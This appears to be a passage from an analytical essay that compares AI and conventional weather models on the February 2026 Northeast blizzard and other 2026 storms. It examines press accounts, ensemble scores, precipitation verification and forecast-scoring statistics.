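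Philadelphia, by contrast, got less snow than first forecast. On Saturday the Mount Holly office in New Jersey, which issues the city's forecasts, called for 16 to 22 inches and a possibly historic storm, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly forecast calls for more than a foot of snow* (2026). On Sunday the office cut this to 12 to 18 inches, and the airport measured 14. In *Philly’s surprisingly cold and snowy winter isn’t over yet*, Anthony Wood quoted Ray Martin, a lead meteorologist at Mount Holly, who conceded that the projections might have been "a little bit high". Stark had worried on Friday about over-warning people, but Martin said, "We don't want people to be under-warned, that's for sure."

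### Why forecasters discounted the GFS

By Friday the GFS had been forecasting a major storm for days. According to Bloomberg, forecasters still held back because the GFS was alone in predicting massive impacts and its past performance made them sceptical.

On Thursday morning, a GFS run predicted three feet of snow in Washington, D.C. The Washington Times reported that the Capital Weather Gang, a team of Washington forecasters, called it an extreme outlier from a model with a bad record that winter. The team put the chance of a foot or more in the city at 5%, and the chance of even one inch at 40%. By early Saturday, when the models broadly agreed on the track, the National Weather Service expected about 3 inches there, according to FFXnow (2026). Forecasters in New York were looking at the same model, and could point to Washington as a case from that week where people had been right to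 ignore it.

The IFS, by contrast, had a good reputation. Alex Calamia (2026), in *What you need to know about the snowstorm heading toward the tri-state*, told News 12 viewers on Friday to expect 3 to 6 inches. Calamia warned that the models were inconsistent with one another, but called the Euro (the IFS) "historically reliable" and considered its moderate snowfall more realistic than the near-miss in one regional model. In Philadelphia, 95.7 BEN FM's *A Major Winter Storm Targets Philly* (2026) reported that most models, including the European one, implied 2 to 4 inches for the city, while the GFS showed "a very different picture".

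The best-known figures on the GFS's track record come from the previous winter. Tony Gigi, a retired National Weather Service meteorologist, added up the snow that each model had forecast for Philadelphia in 2024–25. The total was 129.8 inches for the GFS and 64.8 for the IFS, but the airport measured only 8.1. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Those computer model snow forecasts for Philly were off* described the GFS error as a miss of about ten feet.

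The method explains much of that gap. For each predicted snowfall, Gigi took the highest amount that any run had forecast in the eight days beforehand, using two runs a day, and then added up these maximums:

$$N = \sum_{e} \max_{r} f_{e,r},$$

where $f_{e,r}$ is the snow that run $r$ forecast for event $e$. With two runs a day for eight days, each maximum comes from as many as 16 forecasts. Suppose fifteen of them have no snow and one, a week ahead, has 12 inches. The average forecast is three-quarters of an inch, but the event adds 12 inches to the total. Nobody following the model from day to day would have expected a foot of snow for most of that week.

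A single bad run can also account for a large share of a model's winter total. For 19–20 February 2025, the highest IFS run predicted 17.3 inches and the highest GFS run 13.3, but only a tenth of an inch fell. That event accounted for more than a quarter of the IFS's total for the winter.

The same method, applied to all four daily runs for the 2026 blizzard, would give a GFS forecast of at least 30 inches for Philadelphia, based on the Friday run described earlier. That is more than double what fell, even though the GFS owed its good reputation that season to this storm.

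The comparison between the two models is more informative than either total, because Gigi used the same rule and the same number of daily runs for both. But taking the maximum raises the total of a model whose forecasts vary more from run to run, even if its average is no worse. The GFS's total could be twice the IFS's because it forecast too much snow, because it was erratic, or both. Either would be a good reason to distrust one dramatic GFS run, but a weaker reason to distrust several days of runs that all had a major storm in roughly the right place.

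A forecaster at Upton on Friday needed to know how often a foot of snow had fallen in New York when the GFS was nearly the only model forecasting that much three days ahead. Gigi's count is too limited to show this, because it covers one city in one nearly snowless winter, with hardly any big storms for the GFS to get right. The Inquirer also cited an analysis by the meteorologist Ryan Maue, which found that the IFS's five-day forecasts had been consistently better than the GFS's since 2008. This is stronger evidence for preferring the IFS in general, but an average over many years is little help in deciding which model to believe when the two disagree about a particular nor'easter.

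### What forecasters said about AI

Bob Oravec, a senior branch forecaster at the Weather Prediction Center, was one of two forecasters who signed its cautious discussion early on Friday, when the forecast was still in doubt. Bloomberg reported his view that AI models had not so far made storms of this kind much easier to forecast. "There's no perfect model yet," he said.

This is much milder than the headline above it. Oravec's complaint covers conventional models too, and neither Oravec nor Stark said that an AI forecast had led anyone to wait. Their statements are good evidence of when the alerts went out and of the reasons forecasters gave, but they don't show whether Upton would have acted sooner without AI. That seems doubtful, since Thursday's GFS forecast also differed from those of the other leading conventional models.

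Andrew Kruczkiewicz, a researcher at the Columbia Climate School, was more worried about how people treat AI forecasts. "We're so trained to think anything AI is better," he told Bloomberg. The immediate concern was a possible storm the following week, on which the conventional models and AIFS already disagreed. The forecasts for this blizzard, though, show little sign of undue faith in AI. Broadcasters who relied on a model's reputation, as Calamia did, relied on the Euro's.

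Kruczkiewicz also said that better models do not necessarily simplify decisions. Under a standard rule from decision theory, a precaution that costs $C$ and would prevent a loss $L$ if the storm hits is worth taking when the probability of the storm exceeds $C/L$. A better model improves the estimate of that probability, but people must still judge the harm of closing a city's schools unnecessarily or leaving commuters stranded in a blizzard, along with any loss of public trust from a false alarm. Stark and Martin could therefore have disagreed about when to warn even if they had agreed on every probability.

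### From Bloomberg to the radio

Lauren Rosenthal's story for Bloomberg Law came out on Tuesday 24 February, shortly after noon in New York. The headline had AI losing to "Traditional Models", but the text describes one traditional model that "stood alone" in predicting massive impacts. The other traditional models had not predicted them either, so the headline's comparison is broader than the reporting supports. The story does not name the AI models that were "less certain" about the blizzard or give a snowfall figure from any of their runs.

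The Bloomberg article included qualifications from scientists, who said the GFS had forecast too severe a storm for some Mid-Atlantic areas and had got the storm's duration slightly wrong. Insurance trade publications, including Carrier Management (2026) the next day, reprinted the article with these passages intact.

Yale Environment 360, an online magazine, summarised the story later that week. Its text, reposted as ENN's *A.I. Weather Models Fell Short in Predicting Northeastern Blizzard*, is more exact than Bloomberg's headline in one respect, because it describes a single conventional model outperforming AI. But it leaves out the GFS's errors, the doubts about that model's record, and the fact that the GFS had stood alone, as other conventional models had missed the storm too.

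The magazine added an explanation that was not in Bloomberg's story: AI models learn from past weather, so they may fail on storms with little precedent. This is reasonable in general but doesn't fit this storm well, since the same article ranks it ninth among Manhattan's snowstorms. It fits Providence better, where the storm broke the city's record by nine inches. But a lack of precedent can't explain why the IFS, a conventional model, also did badly.

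By 1 April the story had reached WAMC, a public radio station in Albany. In *AI and weather forecasts*, Randy Simon (2026) said that the blizzard had shown some of AI's shortcomings and called it a "gray swan", a high-impact event that people could foresee but assume to be unlikely. Yale had offered the gray swan idea as a possible explanation, but Simon used it to describe the storm. Simon also suggested that AI models might need physics built into them, and repeated almost unchanged Bloomberg's statement that the AI models were "less certain" than the GFS, which was true for most of the week.

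Press reports are also unreliable evidence of what a model showed at a particular hour. At 4:10 p.m. on Saturday, the Washington Examiner was still describing a European forecast of a much weaker storm that moved out to sea. Nearly twelve hours earlier, Upton's forecasters had written that the models agreed on a low near the benchmark.

### Opposite verdicts

While the snow was still falling, Don Sutherland's *How AI Beat the Old Guard*, on a City University of New York website, reached the opposite conclusion from Bloomberg's. Sutherland compared the forecasts from ECMWF's two models on Tuesday 17 February. AIFS predicted significant snow for the New York area from Sunday into Monday, while the IFS predicted no storm. Sutherland wrote that "AI prevailed in this latest skirmish" and drew a lesson for business about when to trust established methods.

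AIFS produced a good forecast nearly six days ahead, and the comparison is accurate for the runs it uses, but it covers only one point in time. A later IFS run that Tuesday did show a storm, and AIFS stopped showing it the same night. The same comparison made on Tuesday evening might have favored IFS.

CNN's analysis treated the forecasts as one body of guidance that came together too late, and did not pick a best model. The models still disagreed on Friday. They began to agree on a potentially historic storm only on Saturday morning, and even then there was far more uncertainty than normal. Governors and mayors had about two days to convey how serious the threat had become. CNN cited social science research that people tend to cling to the first forecast they hear, and most people in the Northeast had first heard that the storm would probably miss them. It credited officials with a good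 response but thought luck had played a large part. From this point of view, the GFS's early success made little practical difference because few forecasters had been willing to act on it.

The Eyewall's review is the most careful of these accounts and the only one that looked at all four main models. It called the storm "a general GFS victory" and found that AIFS did better than the IFS. It described this as "an encouraging overall performance" rather than a win for AI, and considered AI most useful alongside other models.

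| Account | Models compared | Forecasts considered | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Law | GFS with unnamed AI models | The days up to Friday 20 Feb | AI lost |
| Sutherland | AIFS with IFS | Tuesday 17 Feb | AI won |
| The Eyewall | GFS, IFS, AIGFS and AIFS | Mainly Friday 20 Feb, with earlier and later runs | GFS best, AIFS ahead of IFS |
| CNN | All guidance together | Friday 20 to Saturday 21 Feb | Agreement came too late |

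These verdicts hardly contradict one another, because each compares different forecasts. Bloomberg compared the week's best conventional model with AI models as a group, while Sutherland compared the worst-performing of the leading conventional models with its AI counterpart. The day of the forecast matters as much as the choice of models. NOAA's GFS was far ahead of its AIGFS on Thursday afternoon, but by Friday morning the two forecast similar amounts of snow. AI would have won easily if AIGFS had been compared with the IFS that morning, a pairing none of these accounts singled out. AIGFS forecast roughly three times as much snow as the IFS, and its total was much closer to what fell.

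## Forecasts of the blizzard compared with what was measured

Assessments of the models in late February depended mostly on when each one first forecast a storm and whether its later runs still did. A model can do well on both and still forecast far too little snow for New York. Later studies compared the forecasts with measurements of precipitation and of the low's depth and position, and the models rank differently on each.

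### Precipitation

The Eyewall compared all four main models with radar estimates of the liquid equivalent of the precipitation that fell between 1 p.m. on Sunday 22 February and 1 p.m. on Monday. The forecasts came from Friday morning's runs, two to three days ahead. A longer window would have included rain and snow from a separate system on Friday.

The GFS forecast somewhat too much water overall but correctly placed the larger amounts in Delaware, Long Island and southeastern New England. The IFS was "much too dry". Each centre's AI model resembled its conventional one, except that the AIFS did somewhat better than the IFS.

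So on Friday, which agency ran a model mattered more than whether the model was AI. That morning's snowfall maps in RU848789's forum log fit this pattern. The GFS and AIGFS ranges both included Central Park's total, and AIGFS was only an inch too high for Philadelphia. The top of the AIFS range was about half of what Central Park got, and the top of the IFS range was about a third.

The Eyewall judged its maps by eye and gave no average error, so the gap between AIFS and the IFS could be small. The radar map is also an estimate, because software calculates the rate of precipitation from how strongly it reflects the radar beam. Melting flakes reflect strongly and can inflate the result. The Eyewall attributed the much higher radar totals in Delaware to milder air and some mixing of rain and snow, so the GFS's success there is the least certain of the three. On Long Island and in southeastern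 New England, reports of deep snow on the ground support the radar estimates.

On Friday, forecasters who could consult all these models also predicted too little precipitation. The Weather Prediction Center expected 0.75 to 1.5 inches of water along the coastal corridor, according to Climate Impact Company, and radar estimates in the wettest areas later exceeded 2.25 inches. The National Blend of Models predicted 6 to 12 inches of snow for the corridor's coastal states, while the IFS predicted slightly less and the GFS much more.

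By Saturday NOAA's finer regional models covered the storm, and The Eyewall checked three of them. The 3-kilometre version of the North American Mesoscale model (NAM) correctly placed the wetter areas in southeastern New England, on Long Island and near Delaware. The older, coarser NAM forecast a little too much water in New Jersey. The High-Resolution Rapid Refresh, which NOAA restarts every hour, forecast slightly too much in the wettest places but correctly showed Rhode Island standing out from the rest of New England. All three are conventional models, and they did reasonably well on a day when the IFS was still too dry, so the problem was specific to the IFS rather than general to computing weather from physics.

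### Pressure and wind

On Friday, the GFS forecast a minimum pressure of 958 hectopascals for the storm, and the IFS forecast 972. The actual minimum was about 965, so each forecast was off by about 7 hectopascals, or about a sixth of the storm's one-day fall in pressure.

This comparison is inexact because both forecasts were for Monday afternoon, while the best observed figure, 966 hectopascals, comes from the 7 a.m. surface analysis that ESSIC cites. If the low had started to weaken by the afternoon, the GFS's error was larger than 7 hectopascals and the IFS's was smaller.

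The GFS's low was too deep, but its wind forecast was not too strong. On Friday, Climate Impact Company read the model as forecasting gusts near hurricane force (74 mph) across southeastern Massachusetts late on Monday morning. The highest gust at Montauk Point was 84 mph, and *February 2026 North American blizzard* (2026), a copy of Wikipedia's article on the storm, reports gusts of nearly 100 mph on the New England coast. The strongest gusts at exposed points usually exceed a regional forecast, so these figures don't show that the GFS's winds were too weak. They do suggest that its deep low was a fair warning of the danger.

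Central pressure is also a poor guide to snow in the cities. The two models had pressure errors of the same size, but the IFS's snowfall error in New York was far larger.

### The position of the low

The only published table that scores several ensembles on this storm comes from WindBorne Systems, which sells forecasts from one of them. The company makes and flies long-duration weather balloons and runs an AI model, WeatherMesh-6 (WM-6). Unlike AIFS and AIGFS, WM-6 does its own data assimilation. According to *Assessing the Impact of WindBorne Balloons* (Burg, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2026), it takes an analysis from the IFS ensemble as its first estimate, then corrects it with observations in repeated cycles up to the present. WM-6 therefore also depends on a conventional model, though less directly than AIFS and AIGFS do. Its developers trained it on ERA5, and its output has the same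 0.25-degree grid as AIFS.

WindBorne's *Forecasting Northeast's Strongest Blizzard in a Decade* (2026) gives the percentage of each ensemble's members that placed a low within 300 kilometres of the storm's position in ERA5 at 12 UTC on Monday 23 February. The forecast start dates below are calculated from the lead times.

| Start of run (12 UTC) | Lead time | WM-6 | AIFS ENS | IFS ensemble | GEFS |
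|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 17 Feb | 6 days | 60% | 47% | 25% | 16% |
| Wednesday 18 Feb | 5 days | 72% | 43% | 22% | 42% |
| Thursday 19 Feb | 4 days | 91% | 69% | 25% | 87% |
| Friday 20 Feb | 3 days | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

WM-6 led until Friday, but the order of the models below it changed. GEFS was last on Tuesday, level with AIFS ENS on Wednesday and well ahead of it on Thursday.

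Some of these gaps are too small to mean much. If a share $p$ of an ensemble's possible forecasts would put the low inside the circle, a sample of $n$ members will typically miss that share by about

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 51 members, the AIFS ENS figure for Tuesday would typically vary by 7 percentage points through chance alone. WM-6 led AIFS ENS by 13 points that day. If WM-6 had 50 members, as in the runs that Burg and colleagues describe, chance would typically produce a difference of about 10 points. On Thursday, AIFS ENS and the IFS ensemble differed by 44 points, nearly five times what chance would typically produce.

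AIFS ENS placed the low correctly far more often than the IFS ensemble did, although both start from ECMWF's analysis. This is the best evidence in the table about AI. If poor starting data had been the main problem, the two ensembles should have missed the storm about equally often. Much of the IFS ensemble's error must therefore have arisen in the forecast calculation. The table has no equivalent pair of ensembles for NOAA, because WindBorne left out AIGEFS.

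Sutherland had favored AI on the basis of one pair of single runs from Tuesday. The ensembles support that verdict for that day, with 47% of AIFS ENS members placing a low in the right area, compared with 25% of the conventional ensemble's members. They also make the AIFS's change of forecast that night look less dramatic. The single AIFS run happened to go from showing the storm to losing it altogether, but roughly half the AIFS ensemble showed it throughout. The share of members with a low in the right area fell only to 43% by Wednesday, a difference of two members.

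The IFS ensemble's share stayed at about a quarter for three days, then rose to 100% in a single day. WindBorne writes that the models had converged by 19 February, but its table shows that the IFS ensemble had not.

### The GFS run and its own ensemble

*February 23rd Blizzard* describes the Tuesday GFS run that produced a 967-hectopascal low, which was very close to the real storm in depth and track. But only five of the 31 GEFS members (16% in WindBorne's table) had a low of any depth within 300 kilometres of the right place. The Mount Holly office reported small GEFS snow chances that day, which independently supports WindBorne's figure.

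One reading is that the GFS run was lucky. Suppose it behaved like one more member of GEFS. Its chance of having the low inside the circle would then have been 16% on Tuesday, 42% on Wednesday and 87% on Thursday. If the three days were independent, the chance of succeeding on all of them would be

$$0.16 \times 0.42 \times 0.87 \approx 0.06.$$

The forecasts were not independent. Each analysis builds on an earlier forecast, so a run that predicts the storm makes the next run more likely to predict it. The chance of a streak like the GFS's would be 6% if the forecasts were independent and 16% if success on Tuesday had guaranteed success on the following days, so the actual chance is somewhere in between. Such a streak is unusual but not very surprising, and the GFS's famous consistency that week is weaker evidence of skill than five or ten independent correct forecasts would be.

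The other reading is that the GFS had some real advantage over its ensemble. Its grid spacing is about half the 25 kilometres used by the GEFS, and a finer grid can make a developing storm stronger in the forecast. But the IFS has an even finer grid, and its earlier runs that Tuesday missed the storm. Comparing the GFS with the GEFS control member would be a better test, because both start from the unaltered analysis. If the control also predicted the storm on Tuesday, NOAA's analysis would explain much of the GFS's success. WindBorne's table does not list the control separately.

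A forecaster in New York on Tuesday had good reason to treat the GFS run as one possibility among several. But in Thursday's 12 UTC run, 27 of the 31 members of NOAA's GEFS ensemble had a low in the right area, while regional forecasts issued that morning still kept the storm offshore. Bloomberg's statement that the GFS stood alone may be true of snow amounts, but by Thursday most of the ensemble agreed with the GFS on the position of the low.

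### The limits of WindBorne's figures

A radius of 300 kilometres (186 miles) is very generous for this storm, since WindBorne itself notes that a shift of 50 to 100 miles was decisive. An ensemble member that put the low 180 miles too far southeast counts as a success in the table, even though its forecast would have left New York almost dry. The score also doesn't depend on the depth of the low, so a member that forecast a weak storm scores as well as one that forecast a blizzard.

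In Friday's row, every member of the IFS ensemble had a low inside the circle, but the single IFS run from the same hour forecast only 4 to 7 inches for the corridor. A radius of 100 kilometres might have preserved some differences between the ensembles on Friday and might have changed their ranking on earlier days.

WindBorne gives more detailed measurements for its own model. On Tuesday the 17th it ran WM-6 every hour from 12 to 17 UTC, and the error in the ensemble-mean position fell from 146 to 88 kilometres (91 to 55 miles). That is excellent for a forecast six days ahead, but an error of that size could still determine whether the forecast showed a blizzard in New York. Six runs from a single day are also too few to establish whether hourly updates generally improve forecasts or whether this one improved by chance.

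Burg and colleagues found that the storm was weaker and deepened more slowly in ERA5 than in the Weather Prediction Center's surface analyses. An AI model trained on ERA5 may learn to make storms too weak in the same way, and a comparison with ERA5 would then hide the error. Using ERA5 as the truth could therefore distort a score for central pressure, but it should hardly affect whether a low falls inside a circle 600 kilometres across.

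WindBorne published the study in June and calls it one of several "retrospectives" of WM-6. The company could choose the storm and the measure after seeing the results, and the forecasts may not be the ones customers received in February. The page ends by inviting readers to contact the sales team. Mount Holly's discussion on Tuesday and jconsor's forum post on Thursday fit the table's columns for the three public ensembles, but no one outside the company has provided similar support for the WM-6 column.

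Another version of the study omits the table and adds a claim about Washington, D.C. WindBorne says that six days ahead, WM-6 showed heavy snow as uncertain there but certain in New York. WM-6's temperature forecasts for Washington on Monday morning were good. The six daily runs from the 17th to the 22nd ranged from −0.5 to +0.8 °C, compared with +0.5 °C in ERA5. But the earliest two were below freezing, which favours snow. The precipitation forecasts also varied widely. The 48-hour total was 18.4 millimetres in ERA5. The run of the 17th was close, with 19.4, but the next three had 9.0, 11.2 and 26.0. Those three were wrong by 40 to 50% even though they were made closer to the storm, so the accuracy of the run of the 17th was probably luck.

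The forecast for New York was also uncertain on the 17th. By WindBorne's own count, 40% of WM-6's ensemble members that day had no low within 186 miles of the correct location.

### Detail within the storm

Burg, a WindBorne meteorologist, and colleagues examined shorter-range WM-6 forecasts from runs that started 48 to 60 hours before the low deepened fastest. The 50-member average had the timing, peak strength and location about right, but during the fastest deepening the low was slightly too weak and too far southeast, an error that matters for snow. The real low had swung northwest, toward the coast, at that stage.

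They compared this with one run of the Model for Prediction Across Scales (MPAS), a conventional model, which started at 06 UTC on Saturday. MPAS followed the storm's swing to the northwest better, but weakened the storm too quickly afterwards. The comparison favours MPAS, because averaging 50 members smooths out a sudden turn that some of them may have had. But the slides, which come from a company that sells a global AI model, also refer to the "inherent failure of global AI models" to resolve precipitation features tens of miles across.

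Putman and Partyka (2026), in *NASA's GEOS Model Captures Northeast Blizzard Structure Days in Advance*, describe forecasts from NASA's conventional model, the Goddard Earth Observing System (GEOS), on a 2-kilometre grid. Well over a hundred of its grid boxes would fit inside one AIFS box. NASA's *GMAO's GEOS Model Performs Well With Back-to-Back Winter Storms* explains that, in a similar study of a January storm, GEOS started from a 12.5-kilometre analysis and filled in the finer detail over the United States, including narrow bands of precipitation.

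Putman and Partyka started the model 61, 37 and 13 hours before 13 UTC on 23 February. From each forecast they calculated the image a weather satellite would have taken, and compared it with the real image from the GOES satellites. All three forecasts reproduced the storm's comma-shaped cloud and the cold cloud tops associated with heavy snow. This comparison tests the structure of the clouds but not the snowfall, which images of cloud tops don't measure. Putman and Partyka say a separate brief compares snowfall with reports from storm spotters.

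Their result also has little bearing on whether AI or conventional models forecast better, because they tested no other model and 61 hours is within the period when every ensemble in WindBorne's table had the low in roughly the right area. The result does show that a conventional model can produce realistic detail at a scale that AIFS and AIGFS do not represent.

A network can also add such detail afterwards. In *MERRA-Flow*, Fahad, Putman and colleagues (2026) trained one to turn NASA's 25-kilometre analysis into several possible 3-kilometre versions, and mapped the result for this storm at 17:30 UTC on 23 February. The network received an analysis of the storm as it happened, so the result was not a forecast. They compared the maps with another NASA simulation that follows the same analysis, not with radar or snow measurements.

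Its results for the five weeks around the blizzard help to explain why local snowfall remains uncertain even when the forecast track is correct. The network produced rain cells of a realistic size but often in the wrong place, because conditions averaged over 25 kilometres do not determine where within that area a cell will form. The average of all its members reduced the typical precipitation error by only 0.5% relative to the coarse analysis, compared with 27% for temperature. It also produced 27% less precipitation overall than the reference simulation. AIFS and AIGFS work at about the same coarse scale, so they largely could not predict whether a town would be inside or outside one of the blizzard's heavy bands. The GFS had the same limitation to a lesser degree.

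### What the forecasting centres have published

NOAA has published maps comparing forecasts of this storm with measurements, but no accuracy score. Slides by NOAA's Vijay Tallapragada for a 2026 workshop on reconnaissance flights show GFS forecasts of snow and precipitation from 19 February beside what fell from the 22nd to the 24th. The slides don't include the AIGFS forecast of the blizzard, but Tallapragada writes of AIGFS in general that it "still can't perform well for precipitation forecasts", based on comparisons with the GFS over the West Coast and the contiguous United States. He suggests that its training data contain too few heavy events and that its grid is too coarse for small ones.

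Thursday's forecasts fit that verdict, with AIGFS predicting far less snow than the GFS, but on Friday The Eyewall found the two models' precipitation maps similar. Friday's map covers one day of one large winter storm, and much of the precipitation in such a storm depends on the broad circulation, which AI models forecast well. Tallapragada's comparison also includes smaller, more sudden downpours.

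The Eyewall had hoped to learn why the IFS "floundered" so much more than other models. ECMWF's spring issue, *Newsletter No. 187* (2026), has a case study of Storm Harry in the Mediterranean but none of the blizzard.

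## How AI models did in other storms of 2025 and 2026

ECMWF published a case study of an earlier American snowstorm, in which AIFS also beat the IFS. From 20 to 22 January 2025, snow fell along much of the US Gulf Coast and broke records at several stations. Moldovan and colleagues at ECMWF compared the two models' snowfall forecasts from ten, eight, six and four days ahead. Both models were accurate at four days, but AIFS predicted the storm ten days ahead, earlier than the IFS did. The paper's heading calls the storm Éowyn, but that was a different storm that struck Ireland and Britain later the same week.

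Yale Environment 360 suggested after the February blizzard that AI models may fail on storms with little precedent. The Gulf Coast storm is a counterexample, because AIFS forecast it successfully even though Moldovan and colleagues found no clear counterpart in the model's training data, which ended in 2022. This one success shows that an AI model can forecast snow unlike anything in its training data, but it doesn't show how often that will happen.

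The test was also fairly favorable to AIFS, because ECMWF chose the storm and compared the results with short-range IFS forecasts rather than snow measurements. The first AIFS version that forecasts snowfall went into operation on 25 February 2025, a month after the storm, so forecasters on the Gulf Coast probably did not have these maps in time to use them.

### The winter storms of January 2026

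The first well-documented disagreement between AIGFS and the GFS was over a smaller storm in New England on 18–19 January 2026. The user wxsniss started a discussion on the American Weather forum on 16 January because AIGFS had consistently forecast a much more disruptive storm than the GFS had, even though both models started from the same NOAA analysis.

Afterwards wxsniss judged that AI models had easily beaten conventional ones at forecasting two to five days ahead. Several conventional models, over several runs, had forecast no precipitation beyond the far southeast of Massachusetts, while the AI forecasts consistently extended it farther. Another member, TauntonBlizzard2013, agreed about that range but thought the AI models had forecast somewhat too much precipitation over too wide an area. In the last day or two, conventional models, including fine-grid regional ones, helped to forecast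 the details.

These are enthusiasts' impressions. wxsniss posted 24-hour totals from a network of volunteer observers beside the forecast maps, but nobody calculated an average error. Still, the result was close to the reverse of what happened five weeks later. In January AIGFS consistently forecast the bigger storm. On Thursday 19 February it forecast far too little snow while the GFS forecast stayed steady, so the January storm would have been a poor guide to which of the two to trust that day.

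The much larger storm of 23–27 January left thick ice in the Deep South and feet of snow in Boston and Providence. GEOS, NASA's conventional model, forecast the necessary pattern of cold air and moisture as much as two weeks ahead. The type of precipitation was harder to forecast, because a layer of warm air two to three kilometres up can melt falling snowflakes, and its depth determines whether snow, sleet or freezing rain reaches the ground. According to NASA, GEOS predicted the unusual ten to twelve hours of sleet that followed the snow on 25 January three to four days ahead. NASA did not compare GEOS with any AI model, so this success shows only that a physics-based model could forecast a difficult detail.

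For the storm of 30 January–2 February, the same team used GenCast, Google DeepMind's AI ensemble, and started it from the GEOS analysis. NASA reports that GenCast forecast a strong low off the Carolinas with high confidence five to seven days ahead, and that the low formed. The map in NASA's article is from a slightly shorter range, 108 hours, and shows winds and the pressure pattern several miles up, not snow. NASA gave no score and no conventional forecast from the same date, so readers can't tell whether GenCast predicted the low any earlier than the IFS or GEOS did.

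NASA's scientists and the New England hobbyists nevertheless used the models in much the same way. They used AI to forecast the broad pattern several days ahead, and conventional models to forecast the type and location of precipitation closer to the storm.

### The storm forecast for early March

On the morning of Tuesday 24 February, the models' forecasts differed again. The GFS had at times forecast heavy wintry precipitation in the Northeast from early the following week, and the IFS had shown something similar. Carrier Management reported that AIFS showed a lower threat. This could have been a better test than most, because journalists described the difference before anyone knew the outcome.

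Later that week, the difference had mostly disappeared. WeatherSTEM (2026), a company that sells weather stations and data, published maps of the chance of three inches or more of snow by 4 March. The AIFS and IFS ensembles looked alike, and the GFS put the highest chances a little farther south. None showed a strong signal for a big storm. FOX Weather's *Another 'impactful' winter storm targets Midwest, Northeast* (2026) still forecast significant snow and ice between the Midwest and the Northeast from Sunday 1 March to Tuesday 3 March.

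The GFS had therefore moved toward AIFS's forecast of a lower threat. This is only weak evidence in AIFS's favour, because models can move together and be wrong, as most did on 18 February when they forecast that the blizzard would go out to sea. None of these three accounts reports what fell, so they don't show which model was right.

Measured snowfall might not have settled which model was right either. Carrier Management's report gives no snowfall amount for the GFS forecast and no probability for AIFS's "lower threat". Four inches of snow in New York would have been consistent with a lower threat, but GFS supporters could have pointed out that a winter storm did arrive.

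### Rainstorms measured at gauges

The results for two rainstorms late in 2026 are more precise because The Spread, a website that compares weather models, scored each model's forecasts from one to six days ahead against rain gauges. By then ECMWF had upgraded both its models and NOAA had upgraded AIGFS, so these results don't describe the versions that forecast the blizzard.

In The Spread's *South Texas, 8 - 9 Nov 2026* (2026), 40 gauges averaged 1.63 inches of rain, with 6.58 inches at Brownsville and none in parts of Dallas and Denton. Most models forecast too little rain. AIFS came closest, with an average error 0.10 inches smaller than that of the IFS, and it beat the IFS at 25 gauges.

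NOAA's two models, the GFS and AIGFS, forecast this storm consistently only from four days ahead, while most of the other models forecast it at least six days ahead. AIGFS predicted it at six days but then stopped, much as AIFS did with the blizzard on 17 February. Conventional models had the smallest wind errors, the Canadian model for sustained wind and the IFS for gusts. The margins were under one mile per hour, and the Canadian model was closer than AIGFS, the runner-up, at only 9 of 24 stations. The Spread left the GFS out of the wind ranking because the GFS had forecast the storm at too few lead times.

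The second storm brought rain to Southern California on 1–2 December. The Spread's *Southern California, Dec 1–2, 2026* (2026) used 26 gauges, which recorded between 1.52 and 5.00 inches and averaged 2.94. AIFS had or tied for the smallest error at every lead time, and its overall error was 0.17 inches smaller than the IFS's.

One day ahead, the IFS forecast an average of 2.98 inches across all the gauges, which was almost exactly right, while AIFS was a little too dry at 2.72 inches. AIFS was still at least as accurate at a typical gauge, because the IFS forecast too much rain in some places and too little in others, and these errors cancelled in the average. The AIFS forecast for a typical gauge was off by 0.78 inches, more than a quarter of the rain that fell.

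AIGFS was much less reliable at individual stations. The day before the storm, it forecast 8.89 inches of rain for Burbank, which got 3.44. The usual complaint about AI rain forecasts is that they smooth out local peaks, which would have made the forecast too low. NOAA had changed AIGFS's training in July to reduce blurring. That may have made sharp local errors like this one more likely, though one storm isn't enough evidence to establish it.

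The Spread also measured the distance between where each model forecast the heaviest rain and where gauges recorded it. The distances below are in miles, with averages in the last row.

| Days before the storm | AIFS | AIGFS | GFS | IFS | Canadian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 27 | 17 | 17 | 6 | 10 |
| 5 | 14 | 76 | 71 | 27 | 54 |
| 4 | 18 | 36 | 43 | 80 | 76 |
| 3 | 35 | 17 | 64 | 108 | 32 |
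| 2 | 29 | 6 | 45 | 29 | 45 |
| 1 | 13 | 17 | 11 | 7 | 47 |
| Average | 23 | 28 | 42 | 43 | 44 |

On average, the two AI models placed the rain more accurately than any of the three conventional models. But of the five, the IFS was the best six days and one day ahead, and the worst four and three days ahead. A reviewer who looked only at the first and last forecasts would have judged the IFS the best. Sutherland's verdict on the blizzard also relied on too few forecasts.

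AIFS's lead over the IFS is suggestive in both storms. If the two models were equally good and the gauges were independent, a given model would win at least 25 of 40 gauges about 8% of the time, and at least 17 of 26, as AIFS did in California, also about 8% of the time. But gauges a few miles apart tend to share the same error, so each storm has fewer independent tests than gauges, and the true probability of such a result by chance is higher than 8%. The result is still notable because it agrees with February, when The Eyewall found AIFS ahead of the IFS on precipitation.

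### Hurricane Isaias

In 2026, AI models most clearly outperformed conventional ones in forecasting Hurricane Isaias in October. EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026) reports that Isaias came ashore near Destin, in the Florida Panhandle, at about 9:30 p.m. on 9 October with winds of 105 mph. Conventional models had at first predicted a track toward southeastern Louisiana, roughly 200 miles to the west. Google DeepMind's hurricane model predicted landfall in the western Panhandle from the beginning, according to Meszaros's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (NPR, 2026).

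HurriLab, a weather technology company, scored the ensembles afterwards, and the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry published the preliminary results. HurriLab used the fair energy score, which in its standard form is

$$\mathrm{ES} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lVert x_i - y\rVert \;-\; \frac{1}{2m(m-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert .$$

Here $m$ is the number of members, $x_i$ is the storm's position in member $i$'s forecast and $y$ is its actual position. The first term is the members' average distance from the real storm. The second subtracts half their average distance from one another, which gives an ensemble some credit for representing uncertainty. Lower scores are better. The score is 60 if every member is 60 miles too far west, but about 30 if half of a large ensemble is 60 miles too far west and the other half is 60 miles too far east. Dividing by $m(m-1)$ keeps large ensembles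 from gaining an unfair advantage.

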